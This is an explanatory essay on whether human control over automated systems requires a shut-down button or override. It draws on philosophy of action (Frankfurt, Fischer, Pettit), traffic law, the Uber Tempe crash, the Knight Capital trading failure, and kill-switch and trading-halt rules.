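# Whether control over an automated system requires a general shut-down button

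## The question and the terms it needs

An automated system is a machine or program that carries out part of its work without step-by-step instruction. The people who build, own or use such systems often say they control them, and sometimes, usually after something has gone wrong, say the system is beyond their control. People disagree about what either claim requires, even for a machine as simple as an escalator. Some hold that a person controls a system only if they can switch it off or step in. Others think limits set in advance are enough, and still others think having a switch is weak evidence of control unless further conditions hold.

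Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell near the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, just outside Boston. The steps caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. The people who came past had a marked stop button beside them. The surveillance video, as the legal scholar Perez (2026) describes it in *The Law of Stop*, shows riders passing McCluskey on the parallel staircase for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on, and nobody pressed the button. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that the first emergency call came after roughly eighteen minutes. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

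The escalator had a button throughout. That is a fact about the equipment, whereas a person's ability to use the button in time depended on where they were and what they knew. McCluskey, pinned by the neck, almost certainly could not have used it, and the transit staff, who had the right to stop the machine, were elsewhere. The riders at the bottom could have used it, but no one did for twenty minutes.

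The same escalator caught a second rider's clothing on 31 July. This time the person ahead hit the emergency stop, within about two minutes by Perez's account, and WHDH (2026) reported only a hand injury. In June, passers-by had stopped another escalator in the area the same way, and the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports that the trapped person was unhurt. Between the two accidents at Davis, the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders that they may press the buttons. That may explain the difference, though two accidents are too few to tell. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalator buttons, for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Until then, many riders could not have used the buttons in time because they did not know where to look.

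### Three claims about switches

A *shut-down button*, also called an "off switch" or "kill switch", is any means by which a person can stop a whole system at will. It need not be an actual button, so pulling out a vacuum cleaner's plug counts. An *override* is narrower. It lets a person replace one particular action of a system with their own while the system keeps running. For example, a passenger who holds a lift's doors open with the button inside overrides the lift, which stays in service and closes its doors once the passenger lets go.

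The *necessity claim* is that nobody controls a system without a shut-down button or an override. An earlier form of the idea appears in Harry Frankfurt's example of a driver who coasts downhill without touching anything, but controls the car because he could step in. Since the claim is universal, one counterexample would refute it. This would have to be a system that somebody clearly controls even though nobody can halt it or step in once it is running. The most likely candidates are systems with *advance limits*, which are bounds that someone sets, before a system starts, on where, when and against what it may act. For example, a hire firm sets an advance limit when it caps the speed of its electric scooters. Anyone who thinks that advance limits alone can amount to control has to reject the necessity claim.

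The *sufficiency claim* is that anyone who has a working shut-down button or override controls the system. A counterexample would be a case in which someone has such a switch but does not control the system. Davis station seems to be one. But a defender of the claim can reply that control is a power, that the riders had it, and that the accident was their failure to use it.

"Working" should mean only that the button stops the system when somebody uses it. A defender of the sufficiency claim might also reply that a button nobody thinks of pressing is not really "working". But if "working" also means that the holder knows about the button, has time to reach it and will find the system harmless once it stops, then hardly any case could refute the claim, and it would no longer be a claim about buttons.

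People who demand *stricter criteria* hold that control requires more than having a switch, for example knowledge, time, a safe state to stop in, or responsiveness to the right reasons. Each proposed condition needs its own test. A case where somebody plainly controls a system although the condition isn't met would show that the condition isn't necessary. All these positions would be false if the sufficiency claim were true, since a switch would then be enough.

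The necessity and sufficiency claims are independent, so a person can accept either, both or neither. Someone who accepts both thinks that control is the possession of a switch. The demand for stricter criteria contradicts only the sufficiency claim, since one can consistently require a switch and other things as well. All of these tests also depend on the word "plainly", because a case can refute a claim only if people can agree on who controls the system before they agree on a theory of control.

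### Stopping safely, and people in the loop

A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can be left without causing harm. A stopped escalator is in a safe state because it works as a staircase, but stopping it can still hurt people. Washington's escalators used a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which Perez describes as slowing the steps to rest within 60 inches. An emergency stop takes effect at once and can throw riders off their feet.

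Some systems are not safe to simply switch off. In Perez's example, a chemical plant keeps hot, pressurised and reactive substances contained only while it runs normally. Cutting the power suddenly can let them escape, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Perez objects that the Act leaves open who may order the halt, on what evidence, and what counts as safe.

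Engineers and lawyers also sort systems by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" in which a system senses, decides and acts. Take a garden sprinkler that decides from a soil sensor when to water:

- With a human *in* the loop, the sprinkler sends the owner a request and waters only after the owner approves.
- With a human *on* the loop, it waters by its own decision while the owner watches and can cancel.
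- With the human *off* the loop, it waters all August while the owner is abroad and out of reach.

Usage of these terms varies. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, whom Perez discusses, count a human as "in" the loop whenever she can intervene in an individual decision, so the owner who watches and can cancel would qualify. The owner who is abroad may still have set limits in advance, such as a maximum number of litres a day, so being "off the loop" does not by itself show whether anyone is in control.

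Having a person "in the loop" also does not guarantee control. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person can be present and able to affect some parts of a process but have no influence over the parts that matter more morally. The person may also lack the information or the options to do anything useful. They borrow the example of an operator from the literature on weapons whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". It is doubtful how much this operator controls, even though the operator has a button and uses it every time.

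### Control as responsiveness to reasons

That doubt has led several writers to an older debate about when people are responsible for their own actions. In their 1998 theory, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza say that a person has *guidance control* over an action when it comes from the person's own reasons-responsive mechanism, even if the person could not have done otherwise. The mechanism is the way the person comes to act. It is reasons-responsive if it would lead the person to recognize strong reasons to act differently, and to act on them, across a wide enough range of circumstances. It is the person's own if they have taken responsibility for it, which rules out brainwashing, for instance.

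*Regulative control* is guidance control together with the power to bring about an alternative. Kuilman's Delft dissertation, *AI that Glitters is not Gold* (2025), explains the difference with a driving lesson. A learner slows down and takes a bend properly, but the instructor would have corrected the car if the learner had done something wild. The learner has guidance control of the turn, and the instructor has regulative control. Kuilman adds that the learner might swerve before the instructor can react, so the instructor's power, like that of the riders at Davis station, works only when there is time to use it.

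Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility to machines. If people act through a machine, they reasoned, the machine is part of the mechanism by which those people act, and the same two demands can apply to it. They were trying to give content to *meaningful human control*, the standard, first proposed for weapons, that human control must be substantial and not merely formal. Each demand became a condition that they regard as necessary:

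- *Tracking* is the condition that a system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background fails it. The classifier gave good results on the photographs it had, but it would have labelled any husky in the snow a wolf.
- *Tracing* is the condition that what a system does can be traced to at least one person who understands it and their own responsibility for it. The model is the drunk driver, who is in no state to be responsible at the moment of the crash but was responsible for drinking beforehand. With a machine the trail may lead to somebody else altogether, such as a designer.

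Neither condition refers to a switch. The system may track the reasons of a designer or legislator rather than those of its operator, and those reasons may be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, which seems right if the aim is to establish who is responsible for the attack. Their account is one of the stricter criteria for control, but it does not require good conduct.

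### Who answers, and to whom

These definitions matter largely because people use them to accept or deny responsibility for what a system does. Someone who says "I control it" accepts that responsibility, while someone who says it is "out of my hands" denies being able to direct the system and usually also denies having to answer for it. Kuilman starts from the second kind of statement, using the comic example "Computer says no" from the television show *Little Britain*. He replies by asking whether we didn't design the system that made it say no, and then asks when "out of our control" is a valid answer.

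A drunk driver may have been unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but that doesn't excuse them, because they chose to drink. Likewise, a person who says that an automated system is beyond their control may be right and still be responsible for what it does. People can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who never had effective control. Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang coined the phrase "liability sponge" for the human in an automated system who takes the blame in this way.

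A button that anyone may press makes it harder to assign responsibility. Braddish reported in *Escalator accident* that, after McCluskey's death, the transit authority told the public that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency by pressing the red button. McCluskey's sister wanted the authority to say that it had failed him. Perez observes that when everyone present can stop a machine, it may be impossible afterwards to trace responsibility to anyone. He cites *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.*, a 1997 Maryland case in which the court declined to infer that the escalator's operator had been negligent.

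The people with an interest in such answers are the system's *stakeholders*, meaning anyone who runs it, uses it or is affected by it. Their interests can conflict directly. Kuilman recalls a man convicted in 2018 of eavesdropping on his estranged wife through a wall-mounted tablet meant for the heating and lights. He had a good deal of control over the tablet and used that control against her.

A stakeholder's objection is a *reasonable objection* if others who also want terms acceptable to everyone would have to answer it. The idea comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement. I can't reasonably reject a principle just because it burdens me. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, I must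 also compare my burden with the burdens the alternatives would put on other people, and if every alternative would burden someone else more, I withdraw my objection.

Scanlon's account can be applied to Washington's hidden buttons. Riders who might lose their balance when a prankster presses stop can object to conspicuous buttons, and a rider whose scarf catches in the steps can object to hidden ones. Being strangled is a much heavier burden than being thrown off balance, so theTRAPPED rider's objection outweighs the others. This holds even if pranks would knock over a great many people, because each person objects on their own behalf and small complaints do not add up to outweigh a grave one. The example ignores probability. Very few riders are caught, and how to treat a small risk of a terrible harm is a standing difficulty for the theory. Objections also need not concern well-being. A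 person can reasonably reject a rule that assigns burdens by race, even when a lottery would have imposed the same burden on somebody, because the rule fails to respect that person's standing.

Scanlon uses reasonable objections to explain what makes an act wrong. Kuilman brings them into an account of control through tracking, the requirement that a system respond to the relevant reasons. Somebody must decide which reasons are relevant, and no designer can know them all beforehand. He therefore wants *contestability* in the system's life cycle, meaning that affected people can challenge what the system does and get it changed. One could accept this as good design and still deny that it has anything to do with control, on the ground that only someone who already controls a system can ignore the people who object to it.

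## Drivers: the argument that control is the power to step in

The usual argument for the necessity claim starts from a driver who does nothing. Harry Frankfurt described him in "The Problem of Action" (1978), a paper about people rather than machines. Frankfurt wanted to know why raising an arm is something a person does, while a twitch is something that happens to them. Most philosophers answered that an action has the right kind of cause, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Frankfurt objected that they were looking at the wrong time. He thought the difference depends on whether the movement is under the person's guidance while it happens.

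Frankfurt describes a driver whose car coasts downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with the speed and direction, so he never touches the wheel or the brakes. Frankfurt holds that the driver still guides the car, because he was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and "in a position to do so more or less effectively". Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, calls this a passive form of control, which a person can have without actively controlling anything.

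Frankfurt used the car only as a comparison for the body. But a coasting car has a lot in common with an automated system, since both run by themselves while somebody sits beside the controls. With a few additions, the example becomes an argument for the necessity claim:

1. The coasting driver controls the car, although he does nothing to it on the way down.
2. His control therefore can't consist in anything he is doing to the car.
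3. It doesn't come from whatever set the car moving either, since gravity did that and would have done the same with nobody at the wheel.
4. What remains is that he is ready to step in and able to.
5. If the brakes and steering fail silently halfway down, the car may follow exactly the same path, but he no longer controls it.
6. So a person controls something that runs by itself only while they are able to step in.
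7. An automated system runs by itself, and the only ways to step in are to stop it or to replace one of its actions, which takes a shut-down button or an override.
8. So nobody controls an automated system without a shut-down button or an override.

Frankfurt's own passage stops at step 4 and implies only that the power to step in can be enough for control. Step 6 adds the claim that this power is necessary, and Frankfurt's general account seems to commit him to that too. Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, reads the account as saying that guidance requires being able to intervene, but not actually intervening. This requirement would explain why a child asleep on the back seat doesn't control the car, although the child travels down the same hill by the same route as the driver.

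Step 3 is open to doubt. Suppose the driver had picked the hill, pointed the wheels at an empty field and let off the handbrake. Gravity would have moved the car, but his choices would explain where it went. Frankfurt denies that this matters, because he thinks whether someone guides a movement doesn't depend on what came before it. If he is right, limits set in advance can't amount to control. Otherwise, a person might control a system now through what they did to it last week.

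Philosophers who side with Frankfurt often cite Donald Davidson's climber. The climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire causes the movement that would satisfy it, yet he doesn't let go intentionally. Di Nucci explains this by saying that the climber isn't in control of the rope. The case shows that a fitting cause isn't enough for control, but it leaves open whether something done beforehand could be. Limits carefully chosen in advance are much less accidental than the climber's loss of nerve.

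Alfred Mele, who defends the causal theory, raised a different objection to the example, using two variations that Carter (2023) describes in *The Coast is Not Clear*. In one, a mind-reading demon would paralyse the driver the moment he decided to intervene, but he never decides to, so the demon never acts. Mele concludes that the driver coasts on purpose without being in a position to intervene. But coasting on purpose and controlling the car may be different things, since people ride roller coasters on purpose without controlling them. A defender of the necessity claim can accept that the driver coasts on purpose and still say that the demon, if anyone, controls the car.

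Mele's other driver is reckless. His brakes work, but he has resolved to keep coasting no matter what, so it is odd to call him prepared to intervene. Carter replies that "prepared" should mean "able", and imagines that the reckless man brakes after all when he finds his family standing across the road. This reading suits the necessity claim, which concerns only what a person is able to do. But a driver who ignores the road completely may then count as being in control for as long as the brakes work.

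### The learner and the instructor

Frankfurt's driver is alone, but a learner in a driving-school car shares the controls with an instructor, who has the final say. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, starts with a car that has a hidden fault. The driver turns right in the ordinary way, unaware that the car would have gone right however he turned the wheel. Fischer, speaking as the driver, says "I control the car, but I do not have control over the car". In a footnote he replaces the fault with an instructor, who would have sent the car to the right if the learner had shown any inclination to go elsewhere.

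While the learner drives well, the learner has guidance control of the turn and the instructor has regulative control, as in Kuilman's driving lesson. To test whether the learner's way of driving responds to reasons, Fischer leaves out the instructor and asks whether someone driving in the same way would sometimes go left when there was good reason to, for example because the road to the right was closed. Ordinary drivers have both kinds of control, so they rarely need to distinguish the two.

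Frankfurt and Fischer use "guidance" differently. Frankfurt means the readiness and ability to intervene, so on his account an instructor with a foot over the brake guides the car too. Di Nucci accepts this, because he thinks that a person standing by to intervene takes part in what happens even if they never act, and that two people can have guidance of the same event. Fischer's guidance control belongs to the person whose own way of acting produces the car's turn, so the instructor, who did not produce it, lacks guidance control. Anyone who confuses the two senses will find the necessity claim either obviously true or obviously false, depending on which sense they substitute for the other.

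The claim is that *nobody* controls a system that has no button or override. The learner has control of the turn without the power to make it come out otherwise, but is not a counterexample, because the instructor has an override. The car with the hidden fault is a better candidate because it has no instructor, though the driver presumably still has brakes. If the brakes are useless too, and the car would have made the same trip whatever the driver did, it sounds strained to say that the driver controls it, although on Fischer's theory the driver could still have guidance control.

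Neither car example helps much in understanding the control of a person who only supervises an automated car. The learner has guidance control because he or she steers. A supervisor doesn't steer, so any control the supervisor has must lie in the power to step in. The reasons that shape the car's turns may well be the designers', as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of tracking allows.

### Reins left loose

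Philip Pettit came to the idea of an unused power through political philosophy. He holds that people are unfree if they live at somebody else's mercy, even if that person leaves them alone. Shand (2014), reviewing Pettit's book *Just Freedom*, illustrates this with a horse on a free rein. The horse may go where it likes, but the rider can take up the reins at any moment.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes an employer who could dismiss workers for speaking for or against the government, but lets them say what they like at election time. The workers speak freely only because the employer allows it, and Pettit concludes that the employer's will is "ultimately in charge".

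The rider and the employer hold control in reserve, which differs from the control Frankfurt's driver has. The rider doesn't have to be ready to intervene, only able to do so at will. Mele's reckless driver, who has ruled out braking, would still have control in this sense. But Pettit requires the holder to know about the power, arguing that someone unaware of their means of interfering isn't really able to interfere. By that standard, the escalator riders in Washington who didn't know where the stop buttons were had no control in reserve, even if the buttons worked.

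It is less clear how much responsibility comes with such a power. The employer didn't write the workers' speeches, and a rider whose horse wanders into a neighbour's garden didn't steer it there. But both could have prevented what happened, and that may be enough to blame them. People who point to the holder of an override usually mean this kind of blame, for letting something happen. The time available to step in also varies, from a week for an employer considering a dismissal to the moments before a bolting horse reaches the next fence.

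### What traffic law requires of a driver

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968, which covers most of Europe and many countries elsewhere, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver and says that every driver shall "at all times be able to control his vehicle". The word "able" fits Frankfurt's account, because a driver can be able to control a car while doing nothing to it. As automated driving became feasible, people in Europe worried that the treaty would obstruct it. In 2014 a United Nations working party agreed an amendment, which took effect in 2016.

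Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, infers from the amendment that states regard drivers as still able to control their vehicles if they can "override" or "switch off" the systems that influence the driving. Smith, a law professor, found it striking that governments had used a treaty to give drivers the authority to disable equipment that may be there for safety. A driver could, for example, switch off an automatic brake when it is needed.

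The amendment also counts a system as compatible with driver control if it meets international vehicle regulations, even if the driver cannot override it. Without this alternative, the amendment would endorse the necessity claim. Smith mentions the alternative to qualify his own conclusion, but it is more damaging to the necessity claim, because governments that had to decide what being able to control a car involves did not treat an override as essential. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) finds a similar pairing of manual control and "control-by-design" in transport regulation generally.

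A defender of the claim can answer that the treaty only *deems* such systems compatible with control, and lawmakers can deem something to be so when it isn't. A better answer is that the override at issue is over one system inside the car. Anti-lock brakes pulse faster than any foot could, and in most cars the driver can't turn them off, but the driver can still stop the car. People can therefore control a whole machine without being able to override every part of it, which is compatible with the necessity claim.

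Cars with nobody at the wheel are harder to accommodate. Article 34 bis, the treaty provision that covers them, has been in force since July 2022. Under this provision, a vehicle meets the requirement to have a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical regulations and with domestic law on its operation. The provision has effect only in the country where those rules apply. A state may therefore allow a car on its roads with nobody inside who could control it, and can largely decide for itself whether somebody elsewhere must be able to stop it.

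Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, control requires a shut-down button. The law requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the car remotely while it is running. Once deactivated, the car must bring itself into a condition of minimal risk.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car travels autonomously only if its equipment, not an individual, controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. Where a person may have to take over, the Act calls them the "user-in-charge" and defines them as someone who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. The user-in-charge is immune from many offences that arise from the way the car drives itself. Apart from the automation, Frankfurt's coasting driver closely fits that description, yet Frankfurt says that he *is* in control. The Act doesn't refute Frankfurt,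 since Parliament can define words as it likes, but it does mean that British law can recognise a person's power to take control without treating that power as control or making the person answer for everything the car does.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber had hired her to watch the road and take over if necessary, and the steering wheel and brake pedal worked.

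The car's sensors detected Herzberg in good time, 5.6 seconds before impact according to the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, cites the Board's preliminary report that the software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, and then as a bicycle whose path it could not predict. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to avoid "erratic vehicle behavior", and had not designed the system to alert the driver. Vasquez reached for the wheel just before the collision and braked after it.

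The car was travelling at 40 miles an hour, so an alarm 1.3 seconds before impact would have left Vasquez about 76 feet. People commonly take around a second and a half to react to a surprise and brake, so the car would probably have hit Herzberg before it slowed at all. But Tempe police calculated that a driver who had been watching the road could have stopped about 43 feet short of her, and called the crash "entirely avoidable". They concluded that Vasquez had most likely been watching the television show *The Voice* on her phone. Her lawyers said that she had only been listening to it, and was looking at a messaging program that Uber's staff used for work.

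For several seconds Vasquez was in a position to intervene effectively, but she was not prepared to in the ordinary sense of the word. If Frankfurt's "prepared" means what Mele takes it to mean, the car was not under her guidance. If it means only "able", as Carter proposes, it was, and she also had the kind of reserve power that Pettit describes. The crash does not count against the necessity claim, because the car had an override, but it is a problem for anyone who thinks that control is only the power to step in.

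Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had by then settled with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The Safety Board gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

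Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined "liability sponge" with Tim Hwang, calls this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone gives way in a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the human who takes the blame protects the technology and its makers. In her view, an override may change who gets blamed without giving anyone more control.

There is good evidence that access to the pedals gives drivers like Vasquez less control than it appears to. Chesterman calls it a "legal fiction" that there is a driver, since people whose hands are off the wheel are unlikely to stay attentive enough to take over in an emergency. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial operators in 1983, writing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes.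 Because of this problem, several carmakers have announced that they would skip the level of automation at which drivers may look away but must take over on request. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, also points out that accidents often happen quickly and that intervening late can make them worse.

The reply to Elish is that a distracted driver has control and fails to use it. People say this about someone who texts while driving an ordinary car, and they don't accept the texting as an excuse. Fischer's work on omissions offers a way to test the reply. He imagines that John sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. Unknown to John, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer holds John responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child, because he couldn't have. Vasquez would have been in much the same position if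 Herzberg had come into view 1.3 seconds before the impact. But by the police's figures, a driver who was watching could have stopped in time. So the reply seems right about Vasquez, at least if staying attentive was up to her.

Because of that condition, Elish's objection still has some force. A person can decide not to look at a phone, but it is much harder to decide to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens. A colleague who had kept facing the road that night but missed Herzberg because their mind had drifted would have a far better claim to be in a moral crumple zone, even with the same car and pedals.

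The reply also leaves Uber out. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes that control over an automated car may be spread among governments, regulators, manufacturers and the driver. Uber's engineers could not take the wheel in Tempe, so on Frankfurt's account they were not guiding the car. But they had decided in advance that it would not brake hard by itself in the last 1.3 seconds, and nobody in the car made a more important choice during those seconds. When Uber returned its cars to the road eight months later, it limited them to 25 miles an hour and did not run them at night or in wet weather.

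## Automated trading: the practical case for a kill switch

Vasquez had a few seconds to stop the Uber car, whereas the staff of Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 to stop a program that was trading shares by mistake. The error eventually cost the firm more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

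The program was a router called SMARS. It received a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the number of shares the customer wanted. In late July Knight was adding code to SMARS for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of SMARS's eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked the work.

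On the eighth server, the setting still started Power Peg, which no longer worked properly. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere without retesting Power Peg. After the market opened at 9:30, the server kept sending orders long after the customers' orders were complete.

In 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

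Senior staff noticed the trouble at the opening, when unexplained positions began to accumulate in an account with a limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The account also collected trades from several sources, so the staff couldn't quickly tell where these came from. The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and the setting then started Power Peg on those servers too.

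Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes without a stop, or about $10.2 million a minute. This is only an average, because the loss came from the positions Knight had built up, and the minutes after the failed repair probably cost more than those before it. A stop also wouldn't have got rid of shares Knight had already bought. But at the average rate, stopping after five minutes would have saved the firm roughly $400 million.

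### A stop that needs no diagnosis

The technicians presumably suspected the new code because it was the latest change, a sensible guess, but acting on it made matters worse. A repair works only if the diagnosis is right, whereas a general stop requires only knowing that something is going badly wrong, and Knight's senior staff knew that from the start. Whoever pressed the button would not have needed to know which server was faulty or that Power Peg existed. An override would have been little use because SMARS was making nearly 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to replace one at a time.

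Knight's experience with narrower safeguards strengthens the argument. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly generated price quotes from test data. Knight changed the system responsible, but the SEC later criticised it for fixing only that exact problem. SMARS had a cap on how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but the cap didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Knight is the strongest practical case for a general button because such a button also works against faults that nobody anticipated when designing the narrower safeguards.

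Staff did have some chance to diagnose the fault, though. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Acting on them could have prevented the whole loss, which no button pressed after 9:30 could have done. But a firm can't count on receiving such a specific warning an hour and a half before its next failure.

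A more serious objection is that an automatic limit can also stop a system without anyone diagnosing the fault. If Knight had connected the $2 million limit to its order system, the trading would probably have stopped within seconds, before anyone noticed it. Knight already had automatic shutdowns like this for some of one trading group's strategies. The advantage of a button over a fixed limit is that a person can press it for a reason nobody thought to measure.

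Knight also probably had a shut-down button. The SEC faulted the firm for having no procedures to halt SMARS and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, but it did not find that disconnecting was impossible. If the staff could have disconnected SMARS at 9:31, they had a working shut-down button all along, and the sufficiency claim implies that Knight controlled SMARS for the whole 45 minutes. That is hard to believe, because the staff were trying to stop the trading and failing. Perez points out that pressing the stop button on an escalator takes no expertise or permission. But a technician may well want permission before disconnecting a router that handles about one per cent of all trading in listed American shares.

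### The duty to be able to cancel everything

The SEC adopted the main American rule on the subject, its market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), in November 2010, before the Knight failure. The SEC (2013) described the Knight case, which ended in a $12 million penalty, as its first enforcement action under the rule. Brokers must have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds before they reach the market. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. None of the provisions the SEC cited against Knight mentions a kill switch, so the SEC relied on the rule's general duty to manage risk when it found that guidance on disconnecting was needed.

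Article 12 of a 2017 European regulation on algorithmic trading requires an investment firm to have "kill functionality", a way to cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" immediately in an emergency, on some or all of the venues where it trades. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* lists the text as applicable since 3 January 2018, with no known changes. Britain kept the same wording in its own version, also titled *Article 12 Kill functionality*. The duty covers orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, information that would have helped Knight Capital's staff as much as a shut-down button.

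The duty doesn't require a single shut-down button. A firm asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) whether one button had to cancel every order in every kind of asset. In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA answered that a firm may combine several switches and procedures, as long as "a single decision" can withdraw all orders or any subset of them at once. For firms that do have one button for everything, ESMA recommended "gradual procedures" to limit the risk of disorderly markets.

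Article 12 would not have been enough at Knight. It covers orders that have reached a venue but not yet traded. Besides cancelling those, Knight would have had to disconnect its router, SMARS, to stop it from sending more.

Someone outside the firm can also have a kill switch. The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to have their own kill functionality. A venue uses it when a member is technically unable to delete its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a regulator or the market's operator has suspended trading.

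### Halts that nobody orders

People at Knight had plenty of time to decide, but markets often move too fast for that. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, American exchanges carried out more than 20,000 trades between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled those trades, then introduced automatic pauses for individual stocks. In 2013 they began replacing those pauses with the present "limit up-limit down" system.

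The system sets a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, so a stock that has averaged $25 may trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, a 15-second waiting period begins. If the offers at that price have not been filled or withdrawn by then, trading in the stock stops on every exchange for five minutes and restarts with an auction. The same process applies when the highest bid reaches the top of the band.

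The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 waiting periods and 10,763 pauses in 2025, up from 8,787 pauses in 2024. In an earlier study that the exchanges cited in the Federal Register (2018), 63% of the waiting periods ended within one second without a pause. A person operating a shut-down button would have had to decide within that second, or wait and find that most of the alarms were false.

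The University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) uses share-trading suspensions as its example of an "automated off switch". In it, the safety engineer John McDermid argues that people can override a system only when they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. When they don't, and shutting the system down does no harm, he proposes building in an automatic shutdown. He holds that people still control such a system, but less directly, by deciding beforehand whether to use it. To make that decision, they need good evidence that the switch will detect trouble reliably and act fast enough.

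Nobody can set off an automatic halt at will, so it is not a shut-down button in the ordinary sense. If it is a form of human control at all, that is because people chose the limits in advance, which Frankfurt would say is the wrong time to look for control. Even with that dispute unsettled, we can ask whether the halt responds to people's reasons for installing it, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires. A halt that comes when its designers would have wanted one carries out their decision. It is harder to call it their control if trading stops when they would have let it continue, or continues when they would have stopped it.

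### The halts of 24 August 2015

Both things seem to have happened on Monday 24 August 2015, when American share prices fell sharply at the opening. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the SEC staff's summary of that morning. SPY, the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large companies, had fallen 7.8% below Friday's close by 9:35. Five minutes later it had risen above its opening price.

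A separate mechanism stops all American share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 itself falls by 7%, but it didn't go off. Many companies' shares had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, which does part of its opening by hand on volatile days. Until they did, the index used their closing prices from Friday, and it never showed a fall of more than 5.2%. On the kind of morning it was built for, the mechanism may therefore not have met McDermid's condition that an automated off switch must detect trouble reliably.

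There were 1,278 halts on individual securities, according to SEC staff figures in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of investments and trade like a company's shares. The other 220 were in ordinary shares and other securities. Four in five exchange-traded products had no halts. Trading in one fund stopped 11 times, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). Each halt lasted at least five minutes, so investors could not trade that fund for at least 55 minutes of a six-and-a-half-hour day.

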